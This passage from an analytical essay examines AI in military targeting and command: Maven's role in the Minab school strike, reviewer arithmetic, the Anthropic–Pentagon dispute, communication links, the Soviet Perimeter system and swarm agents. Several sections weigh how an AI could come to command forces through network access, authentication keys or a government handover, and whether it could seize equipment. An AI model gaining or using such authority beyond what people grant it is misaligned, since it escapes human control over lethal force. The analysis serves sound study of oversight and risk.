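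Knowing more about AI seems to help people judge its advice, but the improvement isn't steady. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official who described Claude's modest role in Maven, asked 9,000 people in nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of advice. Those who knew least about AI slightly distrusted it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. The subjects were members of the public with nothing at stake. Trained officers may do better, or their workload may make them do worse.

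During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries worked largely automatically and that crews had learned in training to trust the software.

A second checker can even make errors more common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst working alone catches 80 per cent of outdated entries and so misses 20 per cent. She then gets software that catches 40 per cent. If she stays just as careful, and the two make independent mistakes, together they miss

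0.2 × 0.6 = 12 per cent

But if she relaxes because she expects help, and now catches only half, they miss

0.5 × 0.6 = 30 per cent

which is worse than before the software arrived. If the software was never built to look for outdated entries, they miss 50 per cent.

A headquarters could measure this by slipping known false targets into the queue, as airport security services do with images of weapons, and counting how many its officers approve. The share of real proposals they reject would also be informative. Central Command's fact sheets on Iran gave the number of targets struck but not the number its officers turned down.

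### How many reviewers a thousand targets need

The pace of strikes is a poor guide to how long anyone spent on each target. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, and it is tempting to conclude that officers had 86 seconds to think. That would be true only if one officer reviewed every target on her own, around the clock. If each target gets 30 minutes, the work takes

1,000 × 0.5 hours = 500 hours

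or about 42 reviewers on 12-hour shifts. Half of them are on duty at any moment, and 21 people who each finish a file every half hour do get through one about every 86 seconds between them.

| Review time per target | Hours for 1,000 targets | Reviewers on 12-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 83 | 7 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 42 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 | 167 |

A force the size of Central Command could find 42 reviewers, enough to review 1,000 strikes a day carefully. One officer could also approve that many in a morning without careful review, so the number of strikes alone can't establish how closely each was checked.

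Review takes more people if several specialists have to see each file. If an imagery analyst, a lawyer and three others each need half an hour, the requirement rises to about 210 people. Maven is attractive because it saves labour, but a smaller staff can also mean less time for review. If the 20-person targeting cell from the Army's exercises had to handle 1,000 targets a day, all the work on each target would have to fit into about 14 minutes of one person's time.

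Lacey repeats in Small Wars Journal the claim that Lavender found targets so efficiently that commanders had only 20 seconds to decide on each. In Abraham's original account, however, his sources said that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was a man, after a sample had suggested that the system was right about 90 per cent of the time. The army disputed Abraham's account.

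If his sources are right, the army could have spent much longer than 20 seconds on each name. Reviewing all 37,000 names for half an hour each would have taken 18,500 hours, compared with about 206 hours at 20 seconds each. Forty-two reviewers could have finished the longer reviews in about 37 days. Many of these men were at home when the army attacked them, so a slower check would have meant missing some opportunities to strike but would seldom have left a soldier exposed to immediate fire. An error rate of 10 per cent would mean about 3,700 wrong names on the list, and checking whether a target is a man would remove few of them.

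### Minab

The strike on the school at Minab is the best-documented case of people relying too much on Maven, although the documentation comes at second hand, mainly from officials who described the unreleased inquiry to Bloomberg. Their account appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They described an accumulation of small failures, which fall into three groups:

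| Part of the failure | What happened | What might have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | The main database still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility | A correction at any time in almost ten years |
| Software | Maven took in the entry, and the site emerged as a recommended target for the first day | An automatic check for conflicting evidence |
| Human decisions | Leaders demanded a huge opening attack at short notice, and some staff trusted Maven to catch old data | Someone who looked at a recent image and asked about the playground |

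The wrong entry would also have misled staff working on paper, so the old data may have been enough to cause the strike without any AI. But Maven changed the conditions in which people might have noticed the error. Preparing lists of proposed targets used to take hours, and much of that work now took several minutes. The officials could not explain why some staff trusted Maven to catch old data, which Palantir says it was never meant to do. The analyst in the earlier example similarly becomes less careful because she expects software to catch errors it does not check for.

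Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) recounts that former military officials told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame. They are right that people neglected the database and approved the strike. But relying too much on software is also a human error, and it cannot happen without the software, so blaming humans does not rule out a problem with how Central Command used Maven.

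Staff cuts had removed another check. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. In a 12-hour shift, one person could spend only 43 seconds on each of 1,000 targets, while ten people could have spent about seven minutes on each. The officials thought even a proper review might not have raised the alarm. UN investigators, however, concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence". They found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime.

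Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said it has already caught anomalies. This is an improvement, but it also gives staff a better reason to assume that the software has checked the intelligence.

Whether Maven directed this strike depends on what the approving officers looked at, which the inquiry may show. The Straits Times reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the inquiry's report until after the November midterm elections. The Pentagon still called the inquiry ongoing, though officials had described it as all but complete for months. A House bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of completion, but this deadline would have little effect if the Pentagon never declared the report complete.

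### Does the side that waits lose?

At Minab the hurry came from Washington, which chose the date of the attack and the number of targets. Lacey has a different kind of hurry in mind, one that the enemy imposes. Spelled out, his claim that a military with people in or on the loop will lose needs roughly these steps:

1. Machines on both sides will find and attack targets within seconds.
2. A person needs longer than that to approve an attack.
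3. The side that waits for approval therefore fires later, or less often, than its enemy.
4. A side that fires later or less often loses the early battles.
5. The early battles decide the war.

The argument that human approval takes too long is strongest for close defence. If a missile will hit a ship in 60 seconds, a 20-second approval uses a third of the time. The Pentagon accepted this long ago, which is why supervised defences of ships and bases are exempt from its senior review.

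Elsewhere, the pace of war depends on much besides the time taken to decide. A cruise missile flying at 800 kilometres an hour takes an hour to reach a launcher 800 kilometres away. If finding the launcher and planning the strike take 20 minutes and approval takes 5, the whole sequence takes 85 minutes, and removing human approval would shorten it by about 6 per cent. Waiting for approval does not necessarily reduce the number of strikes either. With 42 reviewers, a force can still attack 1,000 targets a day, each half an hour later than it otherwise would. That delay matters mainly if the target can move.

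Step 4 also needs an opponent who is roughly equal. Lacey regards war as mathematical attrition, so it seems fair to test him with some. In Frederick Lanchester's model of aimed fire, from the First World War, a side's strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. Suppose two sides have identical drones, and human approval reduces one side's rate of fire by 20 per cent. To stay level, it needs n times as many drones, where

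0.8 × n² = 1, so n = 1 / √0.8 ≈ 1.12

A side can make up for the delay with about 12 per cent more drones. If approval halves its rate of fire, it needs 41 per cent more. In this model, a richer state can keep human approval and buy the extra drones. Lacey's best reply is that the model leaves out surprise. If the first salvo destroys most of the other side's drones on the ground, being a minute late could mean defeat, however many drones each side had.

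Errors can reverse the advantage. The accuracy figures are 60 per cent for Maven's software and 84 per cent for human analysts. If these are taken, crudely, as the share of shots that hit a real target, a force that waits for analysts can do the same damage with 29 per cent fewer shots, since 0.60 / 0.84 ≈ 0.71. It would also kill fewer bystanders and fewer of its own side. Lacey can answer that AGI will by definition be as accurate as any analyst. But he also claims that a specialised system would be enough if AGI never came, and he would have to show that such a system was as accurate.

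Speed also makes a shared flaw more damaging. If a force makes 10,000 attacks an hour and its officers need 15 minutes to notice a fault and halt the system, it will make 2,500 more attacks in that time, compared with two or three for a force whose staff approves ten an hour. Lacey expects such systems to defend themselves without authorization if an enemy strikes first, so two of them could start a war over a misread radar track before either government knew of it.

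Lacey may well be right that human approval is too slow when two equal, well-armed states fight with drones at close range. But his conclusion covers whole campaigns, and decisions about where to fight and when to stop can usually wait a few minutes for a person. His argument could still become true if governments believe it. A government that expects its rival to drop human approval has a reason to drop its own, and then machines on both sides would be attacking within seconds.

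### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A state that accepts the argument from speed still has to decide when an autonomous system is reliable enough to use. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over who makes that decision. According to a federal court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (N.D. Cal. 2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

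Amodei objected to using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, arguing that it was not yet reliable enough given how grave a mistake would be. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing laws. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

Hegseth called these concerns understandable when he met Amodei on 24 February. But he insisted that no supplier could hold a veto over the department, and he threatened either to exclude the company or to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during an operation, and that it had asked for an approval role in operational decisions. He based the second claim on a December 2025 meeting where,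 by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception. They may have meant this as a concession, but to an officer with missiles in the air, having to call a company for an exception would look like a veto.

"All lawful uses" would have included fully autonomous weapons, since no American statute bans them and Directive 3000.09 permits them after senior review. Anthropic's limit was therefore stricter than the Pentagon's rule. The Pentagon's view was that the officials who review a weapon, including those in Michael's office, should judge whether it is ready. Anthropic thought it knew better than its customer how its model fails. Both positions are reasonable, and a contract that gives either side the final decision will worry the other.

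On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created to guard against sabotage by adversaries. The next morning Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

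Anthropic sued in two courts, under two different laws, and got opposite results:

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, by two votes to one |
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the exclusion | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
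| Result | Mostly for Anthropic: the measures were illegal retaliation for its criticism | For the Pentagon: the exclusion was lawful |

The judges also saw the technical risk differently. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority in Washington, focused on what happens before delivery. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes him as reasoning that Anthropic was willing and able to enforce its contract through training, so a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage". Both findings can be true, because a company that cannot control a model after delivery can still deliver one that declines certain requests. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new model before approving it. Such tests should catch common refusals but could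 miss one that only a rare wartime request would trigger.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington. She argued that Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries and had not been thinking of an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argued that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive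 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

While the request is pending, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's ruling against the wider bans stands. If the Washington decision survives, suppliers will know that the Pentagon may treat a refusal to allow their models in autonomous weapons as a security risk. The main written limit on such weapons would then be a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite, with a review that its deputy secretary can waive.

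## Communication channels and computing

A decision to strike the launcher beside the warehouse, whoever makes it, has no effect until it reaches a crew. An AI directing a campaign would need channels to carry reports in and orders out. The crew would also need proof of who sent each order, and the AI would need confirmation that the crew had carried it out.

Confirmation is harder than it sounds. Suppose nine messages in ten get through. The order reaches the crew 90 per cent of the time, but the commander hears back only 81 per cent of the time, because the reply can fail too. In the other 19 per cent she hears nothing, for one of two reasons:

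- the order never arrived: 10 per cent
- the order arrived but the reply was lost: 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 per cent

When the commander hears nothing back, there is almost an even chance that the crew has the order. If she repeats it without a serial number, the crew may fire twice. Without other evidence, such as an image of the aircraft taking off, a more intelligent commander would be no better able to tell whether the order had arrived.

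Armed forces test their communication links regularly so that they notice when one fails. Gelii Batenin, a Soviet general interviewed for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), said that his side listened to the hourly test signal on American channels for releasing nuclear weapons. The Soviets believed they would recognise a real release order, so an enemy can get warning from a channel he cannot read.

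A working channel can also deliver a false report. In June 1980 a faulty chip in communications equipment at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, caused false counts of incoming missiles to be sent to other command posts. Officers at those posts had two sets of displays, one with direct data from some of the sensors and one with NORAD's analysis, according to *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). They could therefore compare the two, and an AI would need both the sensor data and the analysis to make the same check.

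### The main links

The figures in this table are rough, and equipment varies a great deal.

| Link | Capacity | Delay | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | Trillions of bits a second | 5 milliseconds per 1,000 km | Diggers, anchors and bombs cut it; ships and aircraft cannot plug in |
| High-orbit satellite | Millions of bits a second per terminal | A quarter of a second each way | Jamming; damage to ground stations |
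| Low-orbit satellites | Up to hundreds of millions of bits a second per terminal | A few hundredths of a second | Jamming; a private company may own them |
| Long-range radio | Thousands of bits a second | Hundredths of a second | The upper atmosphere changes; enemies can locate the transmitter |
| Short-range radio, including most drone links | Thousands to tens of millions of bits a second | Milliseconds | Hills and the horizon; jamming |

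Communication delay matters less for giving orders than for steering a vehicle remotely. Sending an order through a high-orbit satellite and receiving the reply takes about half a second. That is negligible for a commander whose missile will fly for an hour, but a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 14 metres in that time, so a pilot using that link could not steer it through a window.

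Jamming reduces capacity, often without cutting the link completely. The mathematician Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that the most a noisy link can carry is

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

where C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S/N is the strength of the signal divided by that of the noise. With a band of 1 million hertz and a signal 100 times as strong as the noise, the limit is 6.7 million bits a second, enough for good video. If a jammer adds so much noise that the signal is only a tenth as strong, the limit falls to about 140,000 bits. The video stops, but a 200-character order of 1,600 bits still needs only about a hundredth of a second. Real equipment falls short of these limits, and a strong enough jammer stops the order as well. In between, an AI could go on sending orders after it had lost sight of their effects.

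Some drones avoid jamming by unwinding a fibre-optic cable behind them, as both sides in Ukraine have done, but the cable's length limits their range. Others use networks that belong to someone else. TIME's *Ukraine Just Demonstrated What AGI War Could Look Like* reports that Ukraine probably used Russian telecommunications networks to pilot the drones in its Spider's Web attack. This can work for one surprise attack but is a poor basis for a campaign, because the owner can shut the network down.

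Commanders keep backup links, but these help less if the links share a weak point. If two cables each have an independent 5 per cent chance of failing on a given day, both fail on one day in 400. If both cross a bridge that has a 2 per cent chance of being bombed that day, both fail on at least one day in 50.

### What CJADC2 has connected

Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the American effort to connect sensors and forces across the services. The Pentagon began it in 2019 and extended it to allies in 2023. The Watch's *Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization* (2026) calls it a cornerstone of plans for working with allies.

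The original slogan was to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter", so that a destroyer's radar could, for example, guide an army missile. Connecting 300 systems pair by pair takes 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 connections. A common format would require only 300 adapters, but the services bought their systems separately, and contractors own some of the interfaces. In 2025, a senior Air Force official told auditors for GAO's *Defense Command and Control* that the slogan is now largely seen as unrealistic and unhelpful.

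The Pentagon replaced it in October 2024 with a list of 12 functions, including generating courses of action, passing on rules of engagement, sending out orders that leave the method to subordinates, and monitoring the results. The Pentagon wrote the list for human commanders, but an AI commander would also need a network to provide nearly all of these functions.

Parts of this have worked for years. In an August 2020 test, sensors in Arizona tracked simulated enemy forces, and computers in Washington state processed the data and sent fire instructions back to artillery in Arizona. The whole sequence supposedly took 20 seconds, according to The Nation's *The Future of AI Is War*. A signal in fibre covers the roughly 1,700 kilometres between the two sites in about 9 milliseconds, so almost all of the 20 seconds must have been spent on work at either end.

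The Nation treats such tests as steps towards "robot generals". The test suggests that linking a computer to a gun is not a major technical obstacle. But the Army had chosen the guns and the area, and the test did not measure whether the computers could decide the purpose of a battle.

More recent results are better evidence of what commanders can use. Central Command told GAO that data-sharing methods from one experiment let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. Its planners can also see at once whether supplies will support a plan, which used to require documents and slides from separate teams. The 18th Airborne Corps reported processing 55 targets a day in a real operation and believed, but had not shown, that advanced AI could raise this to 5,000. All these figures come from the commands themselves.

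The Army has since equipped three divisions and part of a fourth with an interim network of mostly commercial radios, handheld devices and satellite antennas, according to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026). The network's successor, Next Generation Command and Control, is still a prototype. Soldiers used it in an exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026 (DefenseScoop, *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army's battlefield network modernization plans*, 2026). Army testers found early in 2026 that the prototype's links were resilient, but they had not tested them at full capacity. They left testing the data layer over degraded or broken links for later. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but has no detailed schedule.

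An AI with access to all of this in late 2026 would therefore find many partly connected networks, with some deliberate gaps between them. Auditors found in 2025 that overly strict secrecy rules significantly hindered information sharing, and the leaders of CJADC2 told the auditors that solving such problems was beyond their remit. Even a very capable AI could not solve them unless someone with the power to change the rules followed its advice.

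### Access and authority

Even a perfect network would only let an AI send messages. The crew receiving an order also has to know that it is genuine. In one common method, the sender's device uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the text of the order, and the recipient's device checks that the code matches the text. If anyone changes the time of an attack from 0300 to 0500, the code no longer matches. A serial number or date in the text lets the recipient detect a real order that an enemy has recorded and sent again later.

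An authentication check shows that the sender had the key, but not that he was entitled to give the order or that nobody was threatening him. Some systems therefore require several people to act. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, writes that only Russia's president, defence minister and chief of the general staff have the briefcases that send permission to use nuclear weapons. The permission takes effect when codes arrive from at least two of the briefcases. On this account, a president acting alone could not authorise the use of nuclear weapons, even with access to the network and the highest office in the country.

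Access to a network is much easier to get than authority. A technician who maintains a headquarters' mail server may be able to read a general's orders, but no brigade has a duty to obey the technician. Network designers can deliberately separate access from authority. Under an approach called zero trust, which GAO lists among the technologies that could help CJADC2, the network verifies every user and device and shows each only the data it has permission to see. A ministry could let an AI read every sensor report and draft every order, but require a key on an officer's device to send the orders.

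If the ministry gave the AI its own key, military equipment would accept the AI's orders as genuine. Soldiers might still question whether software can be their superior officer, but a valid key can be enough for an unmanned drone to carry out an order. Whoever controls the keys to an unmanned force may therefore effectively command it.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union faced a version of this problem in the Cold War, when it had to decide who could order a nuclear launch if the people with the authority were dead. It responded with a system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. David Hoffman, who wrote a book about the system, told Daily Kos (2009) that from the late 1970s Soviet leaders feared "decapitation", an attack that would kill them before they could respond.

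The best-known account is Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, which draws on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces. Combined with other descriptions, it gives this sequence:

1. A high official switched Perimeter on in a crisis. The rest of the time it lay mostly dormant.
2. It monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
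3. If it detected one, it checked whether any link to the General Staff's war room still worked.
4. If the line was dead, authority to launch passed to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. The officers there decided whether to launch the command rockets.
6. The rockets carried radio transmitters instead of warheads, and in flight they passed the launch order to the missiles that had survived.

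The third step treats a loss of contact with the leaders as evidence that they are dead, but contact can be lost for other reasons. A single warhead near the war room could have set off the sensors and cut the line while some of the leaders were safe elsewhere. Thompson reports that a high official had to switch the system on first, which kept an earthquake combined with a broken cable from starting the sequence in peacetime. This safeguard did not make the line test more reliable in a war.

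The officers in the bunker went through a checklist. According to The Citizen's *Dead Hand's nuclear revenge*, they checked whether someone had activated Perimeter, whether they had lost contact with the leadership, and whether a nuclear strike had taken place. If all three were true, they had to authorize the launch of the command rockets. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would have done in the bunker, he replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button." If every crew would have followed the checklist without question, the machine would in practice have directed the launch, even though a person pressed the button.

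Yarynich also saw Perimeter as a safeguard against a hasty launch. A leader who received an unverified warning of an attack could switch the system on and wait, because retaliation would follow even if the warning was true and he died. This argument makes sense only if leaders trusted the system, and Smith (2009) notes in *the dead hand* that interviews with former Soviet officials reveal doubts about its reliability.

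Historians still disagree about how much of Perimeter was automatic:

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The system exists | The head of Russia's missile forces confirmed it in 2011 and said it was on duty | Documented |
| Command rockets pass on the order | Several former Soviet officials describe them | Well supported |
| Sensors alone could launch the rockets | Former officials contradict one another | Disputed |
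| Officers on duty made the last decision | Mainly Yarynich's account | Plausible |
| Perimeter uses AI | Unconfirmed reports | Unknown |

A test on 13 November 1984 fits the description of the rockets. Smith reports in *Russia's Doomsday Machine was real* that an intercontinental missile took off about forty minutes after another missile left a test site at Kapustin Yar.

The dispute about the sensors comes from interviews in the early 1990s. Viktor Surikov told Hines and colleagues that he and his staff had designed an automatic trigger, in which seismic, light and radiation sensors would launch the command rockets. He said that his superiors approved it, but that Marshal Akhromeev rejected it on the advice of General Korobushin, and that it "was never realized". General Danilevich likewise said that the Soviets had halted such work because it was too dangerous and unreliable. But *Previously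 Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) points out that several other officials said the trigger was deployed, for use only in crises.

Surikov's evidence deserves some weight because designers seldom claim that their work came to nothing. It is also compatible with Yarynich's account if the sensors informed the officers but could not fire the rockets. RAND, an American research organisation, describes Dead Hand as an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. That description omits the officers in the bunker, whose role is the most important part of the dispute.

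Soviet designers did remove people elsewhere. Ryabikhin recounts that the early-warning satellites were to have a visual channel through which an operator could help assess an attack, but that it was later eliminated. The chief designers argued that highly qualified experts had written the algorithm, whereas operators had less training and were subject to emotion. People still commonly argue for automation this way, comparing an operator who performs badly with an algorithm working under the conditions its designers expected.

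Perimeter needed almost no judgement, because people had decided in advance what the order would be. They had also supplied its sensors, its authority, its rockets and the missiles that would respond to the order. It is good evidence that a state can automate much of the path from a sensor to an order, but much weaker evidence about a campaign, in which the next order depends on how the last one went.

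### Where an AI commander would run

A program that checks a short list of conditions needs very little computing power, but a large language model needs much more. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, fills 1,000 gigabytes of memory if each parameter takes one byte. If a specialised chip holds 100 gigabytes and draws a kilowatt, one copy needs ten chips and perhaps 15 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. A generator on a lorry could supply that. A campaign that ran 1,000 copies at once would need 15 megawatts, which requires a data centre with a large and steady power supply.

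Such a building also needs cooling, spare parts and staff. A lawsuit can threaten its power supply, as the Justice Department argued in the case about Grok's gas turbines. Officials told GAO they feared that the Pentagon could become so dependent on one contractor's AI software that changing suppliers would be slow and expensive.

Running copies in several data centres would make the system harder to destroy, but the copies' orders could conflict. Suppose five centres each run a copy, and an attack cuts the cables between two of them and the other three. If both groups keep giving orders, a brigade may receive two different plans. Engineers commonly prevent this with a majority rule, under which a group may act only if it includes at least three of the five centres. The smaller group then has to stop, even if it is the only one still in contact with the front. If the attack splits the centres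 into groups of two, two and one, no group has a majority and all of them have to stop.

Alternatively, the military could run smaller models where the fighting is. A model with 8 billion parameters, each compressed to half a byte, takes up 4 gigabytes and could run on a small computer that draws 30 watts. If a small drone uses 200 watts to fly and its battery lasts 30 minutes, powering the computer would cut its flight to about 26 minutes. The model would also contain less knowledge than a large one, and once the link failed it would get new information only from the drone's own sensors and any nearby drones. GAO reports that the Army's new network is supposed to give access to data with or without a connection to the cloud, meaning computers in distant data centres.

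### Agents that travel with the swarm

In Small Wars Journal, Lacey proposes running some agents on computers far from the fighting and sending others with the drone swarms "in case communications fail". Each agent would make decisions within the commander's intent and its own assigned authority, and an agent with more authority could override it.

The agents on the drones would have to carry the commander's intent, and Lacey's version of it is 20,000 pages long. At 500 words a page, that is 10 million words, far more than a small model on a drone could take in at once. A person or a larger model would have to shorten the text or train the small model on it, and either method could lose an important exception.

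An override also needs a working link. Suppose the government agrees to a ceasefire while 1,000 swarms are fighting and 70 per cent are in contact. The order to stop reaches 700 swarms at once, and the other 300 keep fighting. If half of the remaining swarms regain contact each hour, 75 are still fighting after two hours, and the expected number falls below one after about nine hours.

Human soldiers have had the same problem. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant, fought on in the Philippines until 1974, 29 years after the war ended, because he thought the leaflets announcing Japan's surrender were forgeries. He stopped when his former commander came and relieved him in person. Onoda had a clear statement of intent, no regular link to his headquarters and a strict idea of whose orders counted.

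Designers can limit this by giving each swarm's authority an expiry time, so that it stops attacking after, say, two hours without contact. But an enemy could then stop the swarm by jamming its link for two hours, and Lacey wants agents on board so that jamming does not stop them. Perimeter took the opposite approach and treated silence, together with signs of a nuclear strike, as grounds for launching. People have to choose between these rules before the link fails.

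Lacey's expectation that the systems will reprogram themselves as they fight makes central control harder still. Sending a new 4-gigabyte model over a link that carries 1 million bits a second takes

4 × 8,000 million bits / 1 million bits per second = 32,000 seconds

or almost nine hours, for each swarm that has such a link. Sending only the changes would be quicker, but a swarm that was out of contact would get neither. By the evening, swarms that started the day with the same model could be running different versions of it and interpreting the same intent differently.

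The longer a force's links were down, the less any one AI would be directing it. The force might still fight very well. Lacey could fairly answer that armies have always relied on captains who are out of contact, and that copies of one model would start out far more alike than any two captains. But a state that wanted firm central direction would have to keep the links working. If it built swarms to survive without them, it would have to accept that it could not always call them back.

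## The forces that carry out orders

Even if the order to strike the launcher reaches an air base with a valid code, armourers still have to hang a missile on an aircraft, other crews have to fuel and inspect it, and a pilot has to fly it to the warehouse. Drones need much of the same work. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) lists what soldiers complete before an ordinary flight of the Shadow, a medium-sized Army drone: an approved flight schedule, a risk assessment, a mission brief, maintenance inspections and preflight checks.

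Anyone who helps carry out a strike can hold it up, though few know enough to judge it. The armourer may not know what the missile is for, while the pilot may see children in a playground. Torges (2026) writes in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that soldiers can question an order that doesn't fit what they see on the ground, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is "manifestly unlawful".

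Refusals have sometimes decided events. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed on its third day. But soldiers often obey when they should not. At My Lai in 1968 American troops killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. Few refused to take part, although one helicopter crew landed between the troops and some of the villagers to stop the killing.

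An AI that sent its orders through soldiers would face the same unreliable check. That check would be weakest when an order looked routine, as the order to strike the school at Minab presumably did.

### Two million troops and their equipment

In his October 2026 essay on AI takeover, Steckler bases much of his scepticism on the size of the American armed forces and the kind of equipment they use. The United States has over two million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad. Its aircraft, warships, tanks and small arms are mostly under guard, need people to operate them and have no connection to the internet. His own company had about $400 million of helicopters, drones, vehicles and other equipment. He thinks AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even if they had controlled the entire internet and the power grid.

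Drones also depend on people. Pilots still fly most of the drones that the military calls AI-enabled, while the AI does narrow tasks such as recognising objects. Someone has to switch on a small drone before it flies, and crews load larger attack drones onto catapults.

An AI would need the military to replace much of this arsenal before it could take it over, and Steckler gives examples of how slowly the military replaces equipment. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s. The Pentagon used 8-inch floppy disks, 1970s technology, in its nuclear command system until 2019. The Air Force recommended replacing the A-10 attack aircraft in 1986 and was still flying it nearly forty years later.

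These cases all involve old equipment that had users and defenders. A new weapon can arrive much faster if it doesn't have to replace anything. Steckler's own Carnegie study describes LUCAS, a cheap attack drone that a firm with perhaps fifteen employees copied from Iran's Shahed. The firm won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. An automated force could therefore be built alongside the crewed one while the A-10s and their pilots remained in service.

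Steckler's evidence also bears more on claims of seizure than on claims of handover. Equipment that needs a crew and has no network link is hard for an AI to seize, but it offers no protection if the crews accept the AI's orders. In Lacey's handover, a government would tell its troops to follow the AI's plans, so the two million people who would obstruct a takeover would instead carry out those plans. They would be too slow for the machine-speed battles Lacey expects, but fast enough for most of a campaign.

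### Eight barriers to automation

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published Steckler's study in August 2026. He drew on his own service and on interviews with officials, companies, academics and people with experience in Ukraine. The study and his October essay share an author and much of their evidence, so they shouldn't count as two independent sources. He uses autonomous drones as a test case for military AI and sorts the obstacles into eight groups. He also considers how a total war against an equal power, such as China, would change those obstacles.

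| Barrier | Example | Effect of a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Object detection on a drone's own computer performs about 30% worse than in the laboratory | More money and talent, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural | Units deployed without the Shadow drones that the Army wanted them to use | Resistance at first, then change |
| Bureaucratic | Two offices shared the purchase of one attack drone | Much faster decisions |
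| Political | Congress has repeatedly kept the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drones | Among the first barriers to fall |
| Industrial | American manufacturers need Chinese batteries and rare earths | More production, but some components would take years |
| Testing | The Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, first flew in 2013, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019 | Faster tests, with some minimum standard |
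| Integration | A warship's captain postponed an AI software update | Still complex, however urgent the need |
| Oversight | Pilots have waited from five minutes to an hour for permission to fire | Some steps speed up, but commanders probably keep the decision |

In 2024, the captain of a ship fighting the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, didn't install an AI system. A defence official told Steckler that the captain was unsure about using it in combat. A captain can keep an AI from directing his ship by not installing it, without having to refuse an order from it. Company commanders did something similar with the Shadow drone. The Army spent about a decade trying to team it with attack helicopters, but one commander left his behind because he had better aircraft for the job.

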